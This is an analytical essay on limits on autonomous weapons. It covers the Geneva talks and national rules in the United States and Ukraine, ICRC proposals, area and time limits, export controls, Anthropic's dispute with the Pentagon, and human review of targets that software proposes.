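According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on 21 November, the last night of the talks, was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

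The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That description is generous, because the expert group had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument and any state can still veto a binding result.

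Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also prefers national controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and proposed allowing five years for the work. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians stalled.

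Other governments' positions are harder to classify. France and Germany joined a call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but in November the Guardian listed them among states that preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. Such support is weak evidence that a government would obey a treaty in war, because a government gives up little by supporting a treaty that others are likely to block.

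### National rules in Washington and Kyiv

The United States already has a national policy, the Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to revise the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The Guardian reported in November that the department had set up a working group on autonomous weapons, but that does not show how far the revision has got.

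The directive can last in either kind of war because it requires little. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not for a person to approve each attack. A commander who needs a weapon quickly can seek a waiver of the directive's senior review. The directive is therefore useful for testing weapons before deployment, but much less useful as a limit that an enemy could rely on.

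Ukraine's defence ministry has a stricter rule that prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rule could change without much public debate.

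The usual argument against holding Ukraine to such rules is that a country fighting for survival cannot wait for diplomats. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." That is his prediction, not the Ukrainian government's position. Ukraine was among the states open to a new protocol in Geneva, and Zelenskyy has urged governments to end the war before machines make battlefield decisions.

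Hoskins is probably right about what happens when a rule becomes a severe burden. But Ukraine has kept its rule, apart from tests, through more than four years of full-scale war, which suggests the burden has so far been bearable. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables have let its pilots attack under jamming while still choosing their targets.

### A person approving each attack

In undefended airspace, keeping a person in control of each shot delays a strike by a few seconds. American Reaper crews kept that control in campaigns where the enemy could not break the link to the aircraft. The RAF's rules in Afghanistan went further and required someone to watch each Brimstone missile until impact.

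How much a limit hampers an army under jamming depends on what it requires a person to do. If someone must approve the target, terminal guidance satisfies the rule, because the pilot marks the target before the link fails. If someone must be able to stop the weapon until it hits, the rule forbids an FPV drone from flying the last few hundred metres on its own. In the earlier example of a $500 drone with a $50 guidance module, losing the guidance would raise the cost of a hit from about $733 to $3,333. Ukraine could use more fibre-optic drones instead, but only where a cable can reach. An army at war could accept a duty to approve targets much more easily than a duty to supervise the whole attack.

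Turkey's delegate followed the same reasoning in Geneva, saying that references to control and human judgement should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey was defending its freedom to develop such weapons, but the distinction between human control and constant control makes sense for any force facing jammers.

Even the easier rule becomes a serious military disadvantage when a weapon has to search beyond the range of its link, as it might over Crimea or the Pacific, or when defenders face massed drones. According to a photo caption in the UNITED24 Media article, interceptors account for nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills, and having to approve each interception could let some attackers through during a large raid. An exemption for shooting down uncrewed aircraft would remove much of the disadvantage against drones with little risk to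 civilians.

Breaches would be hard to detect. The public knows about the Bakhmut test because the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist. He said the drones had no connection to anyone, so people had to fly other drones in afterwards to see what the first ones had hit. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had better evidence, because the wreckage had no antennas. Wreckage with an antenna is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether a pilot was using the antenna.

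The requirement for human approval may also be met only as a formality. Hoskins calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. That criticism fits the reports of Israeli officers approving names in seconds, but it is too sweeping to cover a pilot who spends several minutes finding a tank.

### Attacks on people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes a narrower limit. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting all others to attacking objects that are military by nature. In November, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve human control over the use of force.

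Under the laws of war, an object can become a legitimate target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, so a limit to objects that are military "by nature" excludes many lawful targets. A tank or an air-defence radar is military by nature, while an insurgent's pickup or a house with a command post inside becomes a target through use. Software can be trained to recognise a tank, but it usually cannot detect how a house is being used.

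The proposal would therefore allow most of the autonomy that armies want in a war between states. Harpy could still hunt radars, drones could look for warships, and interceptors could attack Shaheds. Brimstone could search for Soviet tanks but not for pickups in Afghanistan. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, the proposal would also have forbidden Russia to send it to attack a propane tank at a petrol station.

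The ban would restrict an army more if it wanted machines to hunt infantry without pilots. Foot soldiers are important targets in Ukraine, and Turkey practised a swarm attack on simulated infantry in October 2026. A pilot could still mark a soldier and let terminal guidance finish the attack, because the weapon would not have selected him. But under heavy jamming, some soldiers would escape because no pilot could see them. The enemy would face the same restriction, so each side would give up some attacks but lose fewer of its own troops.

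In undefended airspace, the ban would hardly limit military operations, because operators can look at people before attacking them. It would also protect the people software is least able to assess, such as a farmer with a rifle or a wounded soldier who can no longer fight.

The proposal's main weakness is again that outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach. Software recovered from a drone could list "person" among the things it may attack, as the code from Zaporizhzhia reportedly listed objects. Such a list would be easier to check than whether an operator looked at a screen for long enough, but an army could delete or encrypt the code.

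### Limits on area and time

Some armies already accept limits on where and how long a weapon may search, such as Brimstone's preset search distances, because these limits protect their own troops.

These limits would hinder operators very little in undefended airspace, where they can usually find the target before firing, but could be a serious handicap in the Pacific. In the earlier example, a cheap, slow drone had to search about 49,000 square kilometres for a ship that had moved, while a fast missile had to search only about 2,400. A cap of 5,000 square kilometres would allow the missile but rule out the drone, unless the drone received an update on the ship's position in flight. An American commander short of expensive missiles would have a strong reason to exceed the cap.

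Confining an autonomous weapon to a small area does not necessarily make it safe. Suppose its software recognizes 80 percent of the military vehicles it passes and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. The figures below are invented, and both settings use the same software.

| | Nearly empty front | Populated district |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles in 100 square kilometres | 10 | 10 |
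| Civilian vehicles in the same area | 10 | 2,000 |
| Military vehicles recognized | 8 | 8 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for targets | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of matches that are civilian | about 1% | about 71% |

Halving the area halves both correct matches and mistakes, so the share of mistakes stays the same. Even if the software made a tenth as many errors, 20 percent of its matches in the populated district would still be civilian. The commander's choice of where to send the weapon matters most. A time limit helps by reducing the chance that refugees or an ambulance will arrive after the commander has checked the area.

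For the same reason, a rule that works in one war can do harm in another. An instruction to attack any military vehicle in a certain area might be defensible on an emptied stretch of the Ukrainian front. The same instruction, with the same software, could kill mostly civilians in a town where insurgents drive ordinary pickups. Weapons can move between such places quickly. Kargu reached Libya within months of its delivery to Turkish forces.

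Rules that suit counterinsurgency can also fail in a peer war. Requiring a person to watch every missile until impact suited the war in Afghanistan but would prevent many of Ukraine's strikes. Governments could instead base rules on the conditions in which a weapon operates, such as whether civilians are nearby and whether the operator's link to the weapon works. But commanders would judge those conditions, and one who badly wants to attack may decide too easily that an area is empty. Limits on the kinds of object a weapon may attack are less vulnerable to this, because a tank is military by nature in either war.

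### Exports and suppliers

Export conditions reduce the exporter's revenue more than its ability to fight. The December 2025 draft would have states refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. This condition is easy to meet, since a seller can nearly always describe some lawful use for its product. A stricter condition could require the seller to remove a drone's autonomous attack mode or to let inspectors check the software.

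A government buying drones to fight insurgents who lack jammers could accept a model that needs an operator, because it would lose little, but one expecting jamming might look for another seller. Turkey, whose company STM exports the Kargu drone, said in Geneva that nothing in the agreed report should affect legitimate industrial activity or require states to share source code. Without the code, an inspector might be unable to tell whether the seller had removed an autonomous mode or only hidden it.

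Limits on sales can fail when only some sellers adopt them. While the United States was restricting its sales of armed drones in the 2010s, most new buyers went to China. Parts are even harder to control, since the computers that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones were small civilian products.

Companies can also try to limit what their own government does with their products. Anthropic, whose Claude model Palantir had added to Maven, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

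Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

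The government has a reasonable military concern, since a commander would not want a supplier to change or withdraw a tool during a war. But Anthropic was asking for limits on two uses, and obeying the limit on weapons would probably have been a small disadvantage in battle. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model on a server, and the software that guides it can come from many other companies. The limit could matter more if the Pentagon wanted a large model to direct many weapons at once from a headquarters.

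The Pentagon could easily avoid Anthropic's limit by replacing the company. A supplier's condition could last longer if its competitors insisted on the same one, but each competitor could win contracts by dropping it. A single company would also struggle to detect breaches on classified networks unless the customer let it see how people use its software.

### Reviewing targets that software proposes

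None of the limits on autonomous weapons would necessarily change how Israel used Lavender. The Geneva draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, but Lavender proposed people to attack and left engagement to officers and pilots. Even Bondar and Mande's proposal to treat some targeting software as a weapon system applies only to software that can select and engage targets without an operator. The Guardian noted during the November talks that Israel and the United States had used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave nearly all of those strikes to existing law.

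A separate rule could set a minimum review for targets that software proposes. If two officers each had to examine the evidence independently for half an hour, each target would take one hour of work. The American campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, which 34 officers working ten hours each could review. That is more than the 20 people who reportedly ran a targeting cell with Maven, but still a small staff.

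The rule would be a serious burden at the speed some planners want. The Guardian cited media reports that American forces aim to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At an hour of work per decision, that would require 1,000 officers working at all times, so a force with a small staff could not reach that speed and obey the rule.

Jamming is less of a problem for this limit than for a rule that someone approve each drone strike, because officers can review a bunker or an airfield at headquarters, often long before the attack. But a half-hour rule would let a rocket launcher escape if it drives away within five minutes. Armies could reasonably exempt equipment that an officer can recognize in a picture and keep the full review for people and buildings, since a picture seldom shows whether they are legitimate targets.

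In undefended airspace, a force usually has time for a person to review each attack. In Gaza, the obstacle to review was the number of attacks that commanders wanted. Hamas had no targeting software comparable to Israel's, so Israel could not gain from Hamas accepting the same limit. In that kind of war, a rule requiring review depends on the army's own government, courts and allies to enforce it.

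Half an hour would not guarantee a good review, either. Both officers might rely on the same outdated record, as could have happened with the school in Minab. The rule would have to make them check how recent the evidence is and where it came from.

Armies could record what the software proposed, what evidence each officer opened and how long the officer spent on it. Keeping these records would take almost no effort in either kind of war, and investigators could examine them after a strike. When Airwars asked Central Command about a strike in Iraq, it could not say whether the strike had relied on the software. A force that cannot identify which strikes relied on the software cannot show that it followed a review rule, even if it did.
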